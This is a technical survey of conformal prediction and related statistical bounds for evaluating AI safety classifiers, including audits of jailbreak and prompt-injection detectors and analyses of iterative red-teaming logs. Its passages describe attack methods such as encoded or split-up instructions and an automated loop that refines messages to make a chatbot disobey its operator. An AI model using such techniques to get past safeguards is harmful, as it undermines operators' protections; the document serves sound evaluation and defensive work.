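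To keep the actual miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence, the developer has to use the 2nd smallest score. This guarantee is called calibration-conditional because it limits the error rate for the particular calibration set the developer has, except with probability δ (here 5%). The guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets is usually called marginal. For a 5% limit, the calibration-conditional guarantee needs at least 59 harmful prompts, while the marginal guarantee needs 19.

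It also needs more than exchangeability. Suppose a developer shuffles a file of 118 harmful prompts, calibrates on the first 99 and uses the classifier on the other 19. The prompts are exchangeable, and with the threshold at the 2nd smallest score the average miss rate is still at most 2%. But one miss among 19 prompts is a rate of 5.3%, and at least one occurs in 30% of shuffles, far more often than the 3.9% in the table. If the exchangeable sequence could continue indefinitely, the Beta distribution would apply again by de Finetti's theorem, but only to the miss rate on the hidden source that produced that particular sequence.

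### Individual prompts and subgroups

Neither guarantee controls how the misses are spread across harmful prompts. If 5% of harmful prompts are of kind B and the rest are of kind A, a classifier with a 5% miss rate could catch every prompt of kind A and miss every prompt of kind B. Without further assumptions, no useful method can guarantee that it catches each individual harmful prompt with probability at least 95%.

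Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this for prediction sets, and the same argument applies to flags. Suppose such a method works for every source of harmful prompts. Take a source Q and any prompt x, and build a second source that produces x with a tiny probability ε and otherwise draws from Q. Under the second source, x counts as harmful, so the method must flag it with probability at least 95%. But a calibration set of n prompts contains x with probability at most nε, and without x it is distributed like a set from Q. The method must therefore flag x with probability at least 95% − nε under Q as well. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, that probability is at least 95%, even if x is harmless.

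A developer can get guarantees for a few large groups of harmful prompts by defining the groups in advance, for instance by language or topic, and calibrating a separate threshold for each one. This method is called Mondrian conformal prediction, and class-conditional calibration is a special case of it. For a 5% limit, each group needs at least 19 harmful prompts of its own. With fewer, the group's threshold flags everything.

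A cruder approach protects groups that nobody has listed by setting a stricter limit on the overall miss probability. If that probability is at most 0.5%, the miss probability within any group that makes up at least a tenth of harmful prompts is at most 5%, since even if all the misses fell in that group, they would be 0.5% out of 10%. This requires at least 199 harmful prompts and a much lower threshold, which causes more false alarms. For numerical predictions, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can do much better.

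### Conformal risk control

Some mistakes are worse than others. A developer may want to count a missed request for a weapon as 1 and a missed insult as 0.1, and limit the average harm that gets through. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend split conformal prediction to losses of this kind. Let λ be a setting that makes the classifier more cautious as it rises, and let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on example i, which lies between 0 and B and never increases with λ. Their method chooses the smallest λ for which

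(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next example is then at most α. To prove this, suppose we also knew the next example's loss at every setting, and let λ′ be the smallest setting at which the average of all n + 1 losses is at most α. The method replaces the unknown loss with its worst possible value, B, so it never chooses a setting below λ′. Because λ′ does not depend on the order of the n + 1 examples, and exchangeability makes the next example equally likely to be any of them, its expected loss at λ′ is the average of the n + 1 losses, which is at most α. The loss never increases as the setting increases, so the expected loss at the method's chosen setting is also at most α.

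If each loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, a 5% limit with 99 harmful calibration prompts requires (misses + 1)/100 ≤ 5%. This allows four calibration misses, so the threshold is again the 5th smallest score. If losses are graded by harm, the missed prompts can have a total harm of 4, such as four weapon requests at 1 each or 40 insults at 0.1 each.

One of the paper's experiments used images of polyps in the gut and defined the loss as the share of polyp pixels that a model failed to mark. The researchers calibrated on 1,000 images with a limit of 10%, tested on 781 others and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. The average loss was 9.87%, within the limit, but the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%.

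The method fails if a more cautious setting can increase the loss, as when the loss counts both misses and false alarms. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct cases in which the expected loss comes arbitrarily close to B, whatever α is. Their repair replaces the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. The repaired loss never increases with λ, but it may be so large that the chosen setting is of little use. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this repair with one that adjusts only the average loss curve. Adjusting only the average gives a curve that is never higher than the average of the repaired losses, but the threshold rule used with it lacks the finite-sample correction.

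*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two steps. The first shows that if the loss falls as the setting becomes more cautious, the chosen setting is stable when one example is added to the data. The second shows that this stability limits the expected loss. The second step also applies to other losses, provided the chosen setting can be shown to be stable in another way.

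### Controlling the risk with high probability

Conformal risk control bounds the expected loss averaged over calibration sets. Two related methods bound the expected loss for the specific calibration set used, with confidence 1 − δ.

The first, called risk-controlling prediction sets, computes an upper confidence bound on the expected loss at each setting. It then chooses the least cautious setting for which that bound, and the bound at every more cautious setting, is below α. It doesn't need the correction normally required for checking many settings on the same data. The true risk falls as caution rises, so it crosses α at a single setting λ*. The method can choose a setting with too high a risk only if the confidence bound at λ* is false, which happens with probability at most δ. With 99 harmful prompts, a 5% limit and the exact binomial bound, the method allows at most one calibration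 miss, because one miss gives a bound of 4.7% and two give 6.2%. The threshold is the 2nd smallest score, as in the table above.

Learn-then-Test does not require risk to fall as the threshold becomes more cautious, so it can also choose between configurations, such as different models with different thresholds. The developer lists N candidates in advance and tests the hypothesis that each one's risk is above α. When the risk is the miss rate, the p-value is the binomial probability of seeing no more misses than were observed if the true rate were α. A correction for multiple tests keeps the probability of accepting any candidate whose risk is above α below δ. The developer can then pick the accepted candidate with the fewest false alarms.

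The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides δ by N. With ten candidates, a 5% limit and δ = 5%, each p-value must be at most 0.5%. Even a candidate with no misses on 99 prompts has a p-value of 0.62% and fails, but 104 prompts without a miss would be enough. If the developer orders the candidates in advance from most to least cautious and stops testing at the first failure, each test can use the full 5%.

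| Method | What it limits | Sampling assumption | Condition on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | Average error probability | Exchangeable | Right or wrong |
| Conformal risk control | Average loss | Exchangeable | Never rises with caution |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets | Risk after calibration, with confidence 1 − δ | i.i.d. | Risk never rises with caution |
| Learn-then-Test | Risk of every accepted candidate, with confidence 1 − δ | i.i.d. | Any loss with a valid p-value |

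The last two methods need i.i.d. data because the confidence bounds and p-values they use require it. Their guarantees for a single calibration set depend on the observed error rate being close to the true one, which exchangeability alone does not ensure.

### Warnings from a few unsafe examples

The marginal guarantee is useful when unsafe examples are scarce or expensive to collect, because it needs few of them. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao et al., 2023) uses class-conditional calibration to build warning systems for drivers and robots. In the driving system, a model predicts where nearby vehicles will be, and the predicted distance to them is the safety score. The system is calibrated only on situations that turned out to be unsafe, and it warns the driver unless the score is higher than in nearly all of them.

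The researchers tested it on 952 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, using one vehicle trajectory from each because moments within a scene depend on one another. With 50 to 70 unsafe calibration examples, the average miss rate over 100 random splits stayed within the theoretical limit, and the false-alarm rate was well below 1%.

In a second test, the system had to predict when a robot arm would fail to pick up an object. With the miss rate limited to 5%, the system had a 5% miss rate and an 11% false-alarm rate. With a 10% limit, the miss rate was 10% and the false-alarm rate was 4%. Meeting the limit does not show that a classifier can tell safe cases from unsafe ones. When the researchers replaced the safety score with random numbers, the miss rate still met the limit, but the system raised false alarms in 90% to 95% of safe cases.

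Luo and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the false-alarm rate for very small samples. With T unsafe examples and a miss limit of ε, any system that uses only the ranking of scores has a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (T + 1)ε. With nine unsafe examples and a 5% miss limit, the false-alarm rate is at least 50%, however good the score is.

They argue that a high-probability guarantee would take far more data, on the order of 1/ε² examples instead of 1/ε. That estimate comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires 600 clean examples for a 5% limit at 95% confidence. The exact binomial method requires 59, so the stronger guarantee needs about three times the minimum of 19, not thirty times.

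The marginal guarantee requires the calibration examples to be exchangeable with each new situation taken separately, so failures in different new situations may be correlated. Luo and colleagues point out that this matters little to a driver who will face at most one collision, but may matter to a company with a large fleet. They consider the risk small in practice because the miss rate varied little between splits. However, for a 6% limit they report a variance of 0.0014, a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points. Some of that comes from small test sets, but 50 calibration examples would produce a standard deviation of 3.3 points on their own. A company that calibrated once could easily end up with a miss rate of 9%.

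### An audit of jailbreak detectors

The rank argument can also control false alarms when the exchangeable examples are a prompt and its paraphrases rather than a sample of different prompts. *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi, 2026) applies it this way to jailbreak detectors, which are classifiers that look for prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety rules. If a harmless prompt and its paraphrases are exchangeable, a detector's score for any one of them is equally likely to take any rank in the group. A rule that flags a prompt only when its score ranks near the top then has a known false-alarm probability, whatever the detector is. This permutation test needs no assumption about how the harmless prompts were chosen.

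The audit tested five detectors from five vendors on 150 harmless prompts from two collections that test for excessive refusal. At their default thresholds, the detectors flagged between 5% and 92% of the harmless paraphrases. Calibrating thresholds separately for each prompt narrowed that range to between 11% and 23%, but it also reduced the detection rate on JailbreakBench, a set of jailbreak prompts, from 36–100% to 10–42%. Llama Guard 4 still caught 42% of the attacks, while the other four detectors caught only 10% to 14%, about the same rate at which the calibrated detectors flagged harmless prompts.

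Punjabi also found that the ranks were far from uniform. Exchangeable paraphrases give uniform ranks with any fixed detector, apart from the effect of ties, so the finding suggests either that many scores were tied or that the paraphrases were not exchangeable. If they were not exchangeable, the false-alarm guarantee would not apply. Even when it applies, the guarantee limits only false alarms on harmless paraphrases, not missed attacks.

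### Time to an unsafe output

A language model can answer the same prompt safely many times before giving an unsafe response. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) define T as the number of responses up to and including the first unsafe one, and calculate a lower bound on T for each new prompt. If every response had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsafe, a correct 90% lower bound would be 106, because the probability of 105 safe responses in a row is 90%.

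Unsafe responses may be too rare to observe within the testing budget. The method first trains a model to estimate, for each prompt, how many responses are likely to be safe. It then tests a random selection of the calibration prompts, each up to about that number of responses. It weights each tested prompt by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a prompt with a 1 in 4 chance counts four times. The method uses these weighted results to estimate how often a candidate bound would be too high, and adjusts the bound until the estimate is at most 10%.

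The guarantee is calibration-conditional, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of calibration prompts, the coverage is at least 90% minus an error term. When the largest possible weight γ is the same for every candidate bound, this term is √((2γ² + 5) ln(1/δ)/m), where m is the number of calibration prompts. With 20,000 prompts and δ = 5%, it is 3.2 percentage points if γ = 1 and 17.5 points if γ = 10. A small testing budget makes the weights large, so the formal guarantee may be well below 90%.

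In practice the bounds did better. The researchers took 99,442 sentences from RealToxicityPrompts and had a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, complete each one from its first half. An automatic classifier labelled the roughly 30 million responses as toxic or not. With an optimized choice of which prompts to test, coverage stayed close to 90% at every budget. The uncalibrated bounds were too cautious, and a simpler testing scheme gave invalid bounds when the budget was small. Because the labels came from the classifier rather than from human judgement, the bounds describe the time to a response that this classifier labels toxic.

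The responses to one prompt may depend on each other in any way. Davidov and colleagues include the case of an attacker who rewrites a prompt after each refusal, since the whole attack counts as a single example. The starting prompts still have to be i.i.d., so a tester cannot choose the next one because of an earlier success. The new attack has to follow the same procedure as the ones in the calibration set. The number of attempts allowed for each prompt cannot depend on the responses, so a tester cannot give extra attempts to a promising attack.

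## Why iterative red-teaming breaks exchangeability

A single red-teaming procedure can break several sampling assumptions at once. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI procedure that automatically attacks a chatbot that is supposed to follow its operator's instructions even when a user contradicts them. An attacking model writes a user message meant to make the chatbot disobey, learns whether it worked, and revises it. The attacker may stop before using up its budget, and it hands over only its final message. The chatbot then trains on that message, so later attacks face a changed chatbot. OpenAI built this loop to generate training data, which do not need to be exchangeable, but each step would create a different problem for an evaluator computing an error bound from the log.

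### Choosing prompts from earlier results

The binomial derivation assumes that errors are independent and have a constant probability, and a tester who learns from earlier results can break both assumptions. Suppose that p_t, the probability that prompt t is a miss given the earlier results, is 2% until the first miss, which reveals a weakness in the classifier. The tester then exploits that weakness, which raises p_t to 80% for every later prompt.

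The chance that the tester has not found the weakness before prompt t is 0.98^(t−1). Averaging over the two cases gives

Pr(prompt t is a miss) = 0.02 × 0.98^(t−1) + 0.80 × (1 − 0.98^(t−1)) = 0.80 − 0.78 × 0.98^(t−1).

The probability of a miss is 2% at prompt 1, about 51% at prompt 50 and about 69% at prompt 100. If the results were exchangeable, it would be the same at every position. The order matters even for the first two prompts. A miss followed by a catch has probability 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.4%, while a catch followed by a miss has probability 0.98 × 0.02 = 2.0%.

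Suppose the classifier catches the first 50 prompts, as happens in 36% of campaigns. The exact binomial formula gives a 95% upper bound of 5.8%. But the tester has not found the weakness yet, so the search is back where it began. Prompt 100 is the 50th from that point and still has about a 51% chance of being a miss. The 5.8% bound is correct for the 50 prompts already tried, each of which had a 2% chance of being a miss, but it is badly wrong as a forecast for the rest of the campaign.

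Conformal prediction fails on the same example. If the results were exchangeable, the chance of 50 clean prompts and a miss at prompt 100 would be at most 1/51, or about 2%, because a lone miss among 51 prompts would be equally likely to fall on any of them. The actual chance is 0.36 × 0.51, or about 19%.

Adaptive testing is meant to make misses more likely, so an evaluator can rarely assume that the miss probability stays constant. If every prompt had a 2% chance of being a miss, regardless of what the tester had learned from earlier prompts, the results would be i.i.d. and the binomial bound would hold even though the prompts were chosen adaptively.

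### Stopping when the result looks good or bad

The binomial formula also requires that the number of prompts not depend on the results. Suppose the prompts are i.i.d. with a miss rate of 1%, and the tester stops at the first miss. The log then always ends with a miss, so its results are not exchangeable. The observed miss rate, which is one divided by the number of prompts, averages 4.7%, almost five times the true rate. The upper bound happens to be safe in this case, because with one miss it falls below 1% only if the log has at least 473 prompts, and the chance of that is 0.9%.

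Stopping when the results look good makes a falsely low bound more likely. In the earlier example, a second attempt at 473 prompts raised the chance of wrongly obtaining a bound below 1% from 5.0% to 7.6%. A third attempt at 628 prompts, which allows two misses, raises it to 9.3%. If the evaluator is willing to continue indefinitely, the chance is 100%, because random fluctuations will eventually push the observed miss rate far enough below 1%.

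### Keeping only the successful prompts

Suppose a tester draws 500 prompts independently from a source Q, finds 5 misses and saves only those 5. The saved prompts are still i.i.d., because the decision to keep each one depended on that prompt alone. But they are now drawn from the prompts in Q that get past this classifier, where the miss rate is 100%. This breaks the assumption that the test prompts represent Q. Nobody can recover the original 1% miss rate from the saved file without knowing how many prompts the tester threw away.

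Collections of successful attacks are still useful for testing other systems, but the selection affects what the results mean. Guo and colleagues made one of their test sets by running the attack loop against a separate version of the chatbot and keeping the final messages. The score on that set measures resistance to messages refined against another version, not resistance to an attacker who can refine messages against the version under test.

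### Variants of one idea

A tester who gets a request past the classifier by encoding it will probably encode the next twenty requests too. The results then tend to be positively correlated rather than independent, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of prompts, as with the clustered templates.

Iterative red-teaming also breaks the symmetry between old and new prompts that conformal prediction requires. Suppose a calibration set contains 50 attack ideas with 10 variants of each, and the classifier gives all the variants of an idea the same harm score. The developer sets the threshold at the lowest of the 500 scores. If the next prompt were exchangeable with the 500, the chance that it would score below the threshold and be missed would be at most 1/501, or about 0.2%. If it instead uses a new idea, which is equally likely to have any rank among the 51, the chance of a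 miss is 1/51, or about 2%. Shuffling the calibration set would not help, because the new prompt would still use an idea that no calibration prompt shares.

### A classifier patched between rounds

The target rate is specific to one version of the classifier, so a patch changes the rate that the evaluator is trying to bound. If the original version misses 10% of prompts and the patched version misses 2%, a log with 250 prompts from each has an expected miss rate of 6%, which is not the rate of either version. A bound for the patched version can use only the results from that version. Rerunning the old misses is not a fair test if the developer used them to make the patch. A test set becomes less reliable in a similar way when a developer consults it repeatedly.

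Patching a classifier does not always improve it. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) puts probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, through ten rounds of attack and retraining. It scores each version on the same test sets using AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. In one series, the average AUROC of the probes for harmful replies fell from 0.876 to 0.840 after the first round, reached 0.888 after the fifth and ended at 0.878. Since the test sets stayed the same, the changes must have come from the probes.

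### Attackers who differ from the testers

A team could avoid every problem described so far and still get a bound that may not hold for real attacks. If it draws prompts independently from its own testers and never changes the classifier, the exact method correctly bounds the miss rate on those testers' prompts. Extending that bound to future prompts requires assuming that they come from the same source.

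A classifier can perform much worse on prompts from a new source. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts and trained classifiers on the activations of several language models. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.997 on new examples from datasets used in training. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it. Part of the problem was that the datasets were easy to tell apart. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time, and several datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognizing the dataset was often enough to get the label right.

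How much a classifier's performance drops on a new source also depends on what it detects. Checkervarty trained probes on one kind of generated conversation and tested them on others. On the unfamiliar kinds, probes for high-stakes situations had a median AUROC of 0.98, but probes for whether a reply followed the user's instruction had a median of only 0.80. An evaluator can measure such gaps between known sources, but can't use them to bound the error for attackers whose methods nobody has sampled.

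### Splitting a finished corpus at random

Evaluators often test on a random part of a red-team corpus and use the rest for training or calibration. Random splitting makes the two parts exchangeable no matter how the testers produced the prompts, but the resulting bound applies only to that corpus.

Suppose the tester in the find-then-exploit example finds the weakness at prompt 76 and then gets 19 misses in the next 24 prompts, for a total of 20 misses in 100. An evaluator shuffles the log and divides it into halves of 50. If the first half has 10 misses, the exact 95% bound is about 32%, and the second half's miss rate of 20% is well below it. Across repeated splits, the bound from the first half is above the log's overall rate of 20% about 99% of the time. Yet the tester's next prompt has an 80% chance of being a miss. Shuffling discarded the order of the results, which was the evidence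 that misses were becoming more frequent.

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) shows how large the gap can be with a real classifier, in this case one that detects prompt injections, which are instructions that try to divert an AI application from its task. Akhi held back a random 10% of the training pool, about 420 prompts, and the classifier labelled all of them correctly. For that result, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 0.7% on the error rate.

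Akhi then tested the same kind of classifier on a set that included three types of attack missing from its training data: encoded text, instructions split into pieces, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, not far above the 66.0% a classifier would get by flagging everything. The classifier caught only 18.2% of the encoded attacks. In the random split, 70.1% of the held-out prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

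Adding 24 encoded and split-up examples to the training data raised performance on a test of these attacks from 66.7% to 96.5%, so the missing attack types were not especially hard to detect. An evaluator with only the random split would have seen no sign that the classifier needed those examples.

### What an attack success rate estimates

An attack success rate depends on a success criterion, a source of harmful requests and the attack conditions, including the attacker's method, information and resources. Chouldechova and colleagues call a definition of all three a probabilistic threat model, and argue that without one the rate does not estimate anything. They also want evaluators to say how they combine several attempts at one request into a single result.

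A published comparison of two ways to attack Llama 2 13B Chat reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method sampled 392 responses to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while the second produced a single response per request. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is 98%. The comparison therefore cannot show which method is better.

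Sampling many responses to unmodified requests can succeed almost as often as an elaborate attack. An earlier study gave Llama 2 7B Chat 160 harmful requests in their original wording and reported a success rate of 31% with one response each. The best attack in that study scored 88% with about 50 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each of the original requests, using a setting that made the responses more varied, and counted a request as successful if any response was. Their success rate was 83%, though they used a different automatic judge, so the two studies' figures are not strictly comparable.

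A stated threat model is necessary but not sufficient, because the judge that decides which attacks succeeded also makes mistakes. In one constructed example, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of the responses from each correctly. But it marks failed attacks as successful more often for one system than for the other, so the expected measured rates are 60% for the first and 46% for the second.

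Red-teaming can still be useful when no threat model exists. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that a single successful attack proves that a failure is possible, and that red-teaming can reveal kinds of failure nobody had thought of. They object to treating the share of successful attacks as a measurement. For an adaptive campaign, the conditions would have to include the whole search procedure: who the testers are, what feedback they get, how many prompts they may try and when they stop. Once an evaluator fixes all of these, one run of the procedure is one draw from a well-defined source.

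### Whole campaigns as the unit

Exchangeability can hold between campaigns even though it fails within them. Suppose each campaign has a new operator or random seed, follows the same procedure against the same version of the classifier, and uses nothing learned from another campaign. The campaigns are then independent draws from the same distribution. Within a campaign, the operator can still learn from earlier results, repeat a successful idea or stop early, because these choices are part of the procedure that the evaluator is sampling.

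The exact binomial method then applies with campaigns in place of prompts. A campaign succeeds if it finds at least one miss in 100 prompts. In the find-then-exploit example, the campaign success rate is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. An evaluator who runs a few fresh campaigns will probably discover the problem, but one who counts prompts within a single campaign may not, because that campaign might happen to find no misses.

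Counting campaigns instead of prompts makes the sample much smaller. Five hundred prompts make only five campaigns of 100. If all five fail, the 95% upper bound on the campaign success rate is 45%, whereas 500 independent prompts with no misses would give an upper bound of 0.6% on the miss rate. Getting the campaign bound below 5% takes 59 unsuccessful campaigns, or 5,900 prompts.

If the evaluator wants the share of prompts missed, each campaign gives one number between 0 and 1. In the example, these shares average 46%. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound on the true mean, but with 20 campaigns that bound is 27 percentage points above the observed mean.

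*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to robotics. A person watches a robot and stops it when its behaviour looks unsafe. The robot's successive positions within a run depend strongly on one another, so the method keeps only the state at which the person stopped each unsafe run. These states are independent across runs. The method then uses conformal prediction to draw a warning region around them. On average over data sets, the region fails to warn of at most a chosen share of future unsafe runs, provided that the robot keeps the same control policy and starts under similar conditions.

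Human red-teaming results also vary greatly with the unit. Guo and colleagues hired 127 people to try to make three systems violate 19 types of instruction, such as to keep a password secret. Each person attacked ten combinations of system and instruction type, and could refine an attack after every failure. The systems were OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini, a version trained to resist such attacks, and the trained version with a monitor checking its responses.

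| System | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Success rate per task | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 32.84 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| Trained version | 265 | 52.39 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| Trained version with monitor | 268 | 43.08 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

For GPT-5-Mini, the rate per task (36.2%) is 24 times the rate per attempt (1.5%). An operator worried about a determined attacker would want a figure like the rate per task, and quoting the rate per attempt would make the same system look much safer. The 1.5% also needs a definition, because dividing the number of successful tasks by the total number of attempts would give about 1.1%. The published figure must come from some other calculation, perhaps an average of the rates for individual tasks.

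The number of attempts also depended on the results. People made 52 attempts per task against the trained version and 33 against the original, so the rates per attempt partly reflect when people gave up.

The tasks are closer to independent than the attempts are, but the same person did several tasks and could reuse a trick from one in the next. A cautious evaluator would therefore treat each person as a cluster. If people had exchanged successful prompts, even the results of different people would have been dependent. The payment scheme discouraged this, because those who succeeded on a combination shared a bonus, usually $510, and helping a colleague succeed would reduce one's own share.

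### Testing for exchangeability

Evaluators can also test whether a sequence of results is exchangeable. The standard online method, a conformal test martingale, works like a betting game. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Betting on Moments*, describes it in roughly these steps:

1. Give each prompt a score for how unusual it is. In a red-team log, the score could be 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch.
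2. After prompt n, compute p_n = (number of prompts so far with a higher score + θ × number with an equal score)/n. Here θ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, and the prompt counts as equal to itself. If the sequence is exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
3. Start with a capital of 1. Before each new p-value, choose a non-negative betting function f whose average between 0 and 1 is 1, then multiply the capital by f(p_n).
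4. Raise an alarm if the capital reaches a preset level C.

If the sequence is exchangeable, the expected capital after each bet equals the capital before it, so the capital is a martingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches C is at most 1/C. With the alarm level set at 20, an exchangeable sequence has at most a 5% chance of triggering an alarm, however long the test runs.

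Such a test could bet on the runs of misses in the find-then-exploit log. Suppose the classifier catches 75 prompts and then misses several in a row. The first miss has a p-value below 1/76, the second below 2/77 and the third below 3/78. With the betting function f(p) = 1.5 − p, each of these misses multiplies the test's capital by almost 1.5. *Conformal testing* (2021) designs bets for a similar pattern, a series of binary results that each depend on the one before.

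The capital tends to shrink while the data are exchangeable, so a test that has run for a long time may be slow to detect a change. A small capital is only weak evidence that the sequence is exchangeable, because the evaluator may have bet on the wrong kind of pattern.

An alarm does not identify which assumption failed. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, studied these tests as monitors for models that forecast 96 time steps ahead. Consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 target values, so their errors are strongly related. In simulations of an unchanging process, the test raised a false alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when each forecast had fresh noise in its targets, as expected for a 5% limit. When consecutive forecasts shared their targets, false alarms occurred in 58 or 59 of 60 runs. Using only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee. A red-team log full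 of close variants could cause an alarm in the same way, even if the tester's average success rate never changed.

No test of the corpus alone can detect a difference between the corpus and later traffic. The p-values compare prompts in the corpus with one another, so they don't depend on whether later attackers resemble the testers. Shuffling the corpus first makes the test even less informative, because it guarantees exchangeability. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reports a test on 9,298 images of handwritten digits. With the images in their original order, the test's capital grew from 1 to 4.71 × 10^18, which is overwhelming evidence against exchangeability. After a random shuffle, it ended at 0.0142.

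The test can detect a new source only after examples from that source arrive. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict the quality of white wines. They then ran the test on about 1,100 white wines held out of training, followed by 1,599 more wines. The test raised no alarm when the additional wines were also white, but its capital reached about 10^70 when they were red. No one could have learned from the white wines alone how the model would perform on the red ones.

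Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend these tests for monitoring a model after deployment. For a safety classifier, the evaluator would have to label some of the new prompts to learn which ones the classifier missed. A test that scores each example only by its distance from the training data needs no labels, and in further experiments on the wines it raised an alarm after a median of 29 red wines. But such a test reacts to any change in the inputs, even one that doesn't affect the error rate.

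## Conformal guarantees when the data drift in an unknown way

A test can detect that data are not exchangeable, but it does not measure how much this weakens a conformal guarantee. Barber and colleagues prove a bound on the loss that holds for any sequence of data, including adaptively chosen data. The bound depends on how much the distribution of the sequence changes when the new example is swapped with a calibration example.

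### The swap theorem

The theorem uses total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

d(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. In the earlier example with two kinds of harmful prompt, kind B made up 5% of the prompts from one source and 50% from the other, so the distance between the sources is 0.45.

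Let Z be a sequence of n harmful calibration prompts followed by a new harmful prompt, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence with calibration prompt i and the new prompt swapped. The developer gives each calibration prompt a weight between 0 and 1 before seeing the data. The new prompt has weight 1, and dividing every weight by the total gives shares w₁, …, wₙ₊₁. The flagging threshold is the highest value at which the calibration prompts scoring below it, together with the new prompt, have a share of at most α. With 99 equally weighted prompts and a 5% limit, this is again the 5th smallest score. The theorem is

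Pr(the new prompt is a miss) ≤ α + w₁ d(Z, Z¹) + … + wₙ d(Z, Zⁿ).

The sum is the lost coverage. If the data are exchangeable, a swap leaves the distribution unchanged, so every distance is zero and the original guarantee holds for any weights.

With equal weights, the proof takes three steps.

1. Call a position in the sequence strange if its score is among the lowest α(n + 1), rounded down. At most a share α of the positions can be strange.
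2. The new prompt is a miss only if its position is strange. In Zⁱ the new prompt stands at position i, so the probability of a miss is at most the probability that position i is strange in Zⁱ.
3. That probability exceeds the probability that position i is strange in Z by at most d(Z, Zⁱ). Averaging over all n + 1 positions gives at most α, from step 1, plus the average distance.

For unequal weights, Barber and colleagues pick the position to swap at random, with probabilities equal to the shares, and the same averaging works.

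The theorem requires a weaker condition than near-exchangeability. Suppose the chance that a prompt is of kind B alternates between 49% and 51% from one prompt to the next. In a long log, this alternation would almost certainly distinguish the sequence from any exchangeable one. But swapping two prompts hardly changes the distribution, so the theorem limits the lost coverage to 4 percentage points.

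### A shift of 0.1

Suppose the calibration prompts are independent draws from one source, and the new prompt is an independent draw from a source at distance 0.1. Swapping the new prompt with a calibration prompt changes the distribution at two positions. We can construct the original and swapped sequences together so that they agree at each of these positions with probability 0.9, and so at both with probability 0.81. The distance between the sequences is then at most 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The theorem therefore allows a loss of about 19 points, which lowers a 95% guarantee to 76% and raises the limit on misses from 5% to 24%.

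A more direct argument gives a tighter bound in this case. Correia and Louizos (2025) explain in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* that the threshold depends only on the calibration prompts. Changing the source of the new prompt can therefore change the probability of a miss by at most the distance itself. The loss is at most 10 points, so the guarantee becomes 85%. The full loss can occur if a tenth of the harmful traffic moves from attacks that the classifier always catches to a new attack that it always misses, which raises the miss rate from 5% to 15%. The theorem gives a larger figure because it also covers calibration prompts that depend on one another or come from different sources.

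For independent data, Barber and colleagues give a second bound that depends on the direction of the mismatch. If 90% of the calibration source matches the deployment source, the miss limit rises from 5% to 5%/0.9 = 5.6%, whatever the other 10% contains. If half the calibration source is irrelevant, the limit is 10%. The bound gives no protection when deployment includes attacks that are absent from calibration. If those attacks make up 10% of deployment and the classifier misses them all, the miss rate is about 14.5%. A developer who is unsure which attacks will appear is therefore safer calibrating on too many kinds than too few, although the extra kinds may cause more false alarms.

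### Weights for gradual drift

If attacks change gradually, recent prompts are a better guide than old ones. A common choice is to give weight ρᵏ to a calibration prompt that came k places before the new one, with ρ slightly below 1. Suppose the prompts are independent and the distance between sources grows by at most 0.0001 per place. With 1,000 calibration prompts, the theorem allows a loss of up to 10 points if the weights are equal and about 2 points if ρ = 0.99.

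After a sudden change, the loss is at most ρᵏ once k prompts from the new source have arrived. With ρ = 0.99, this bound is about 37 percentage points after 100 prompts and 5 after 300. A smaller ρ reduces the old source's weight faster but leaves less data for setting the threshold. At ρ = 0.9, the new prompt has about a tenth of the total weight, so the only way to meet a 5% limit is to flag everything.

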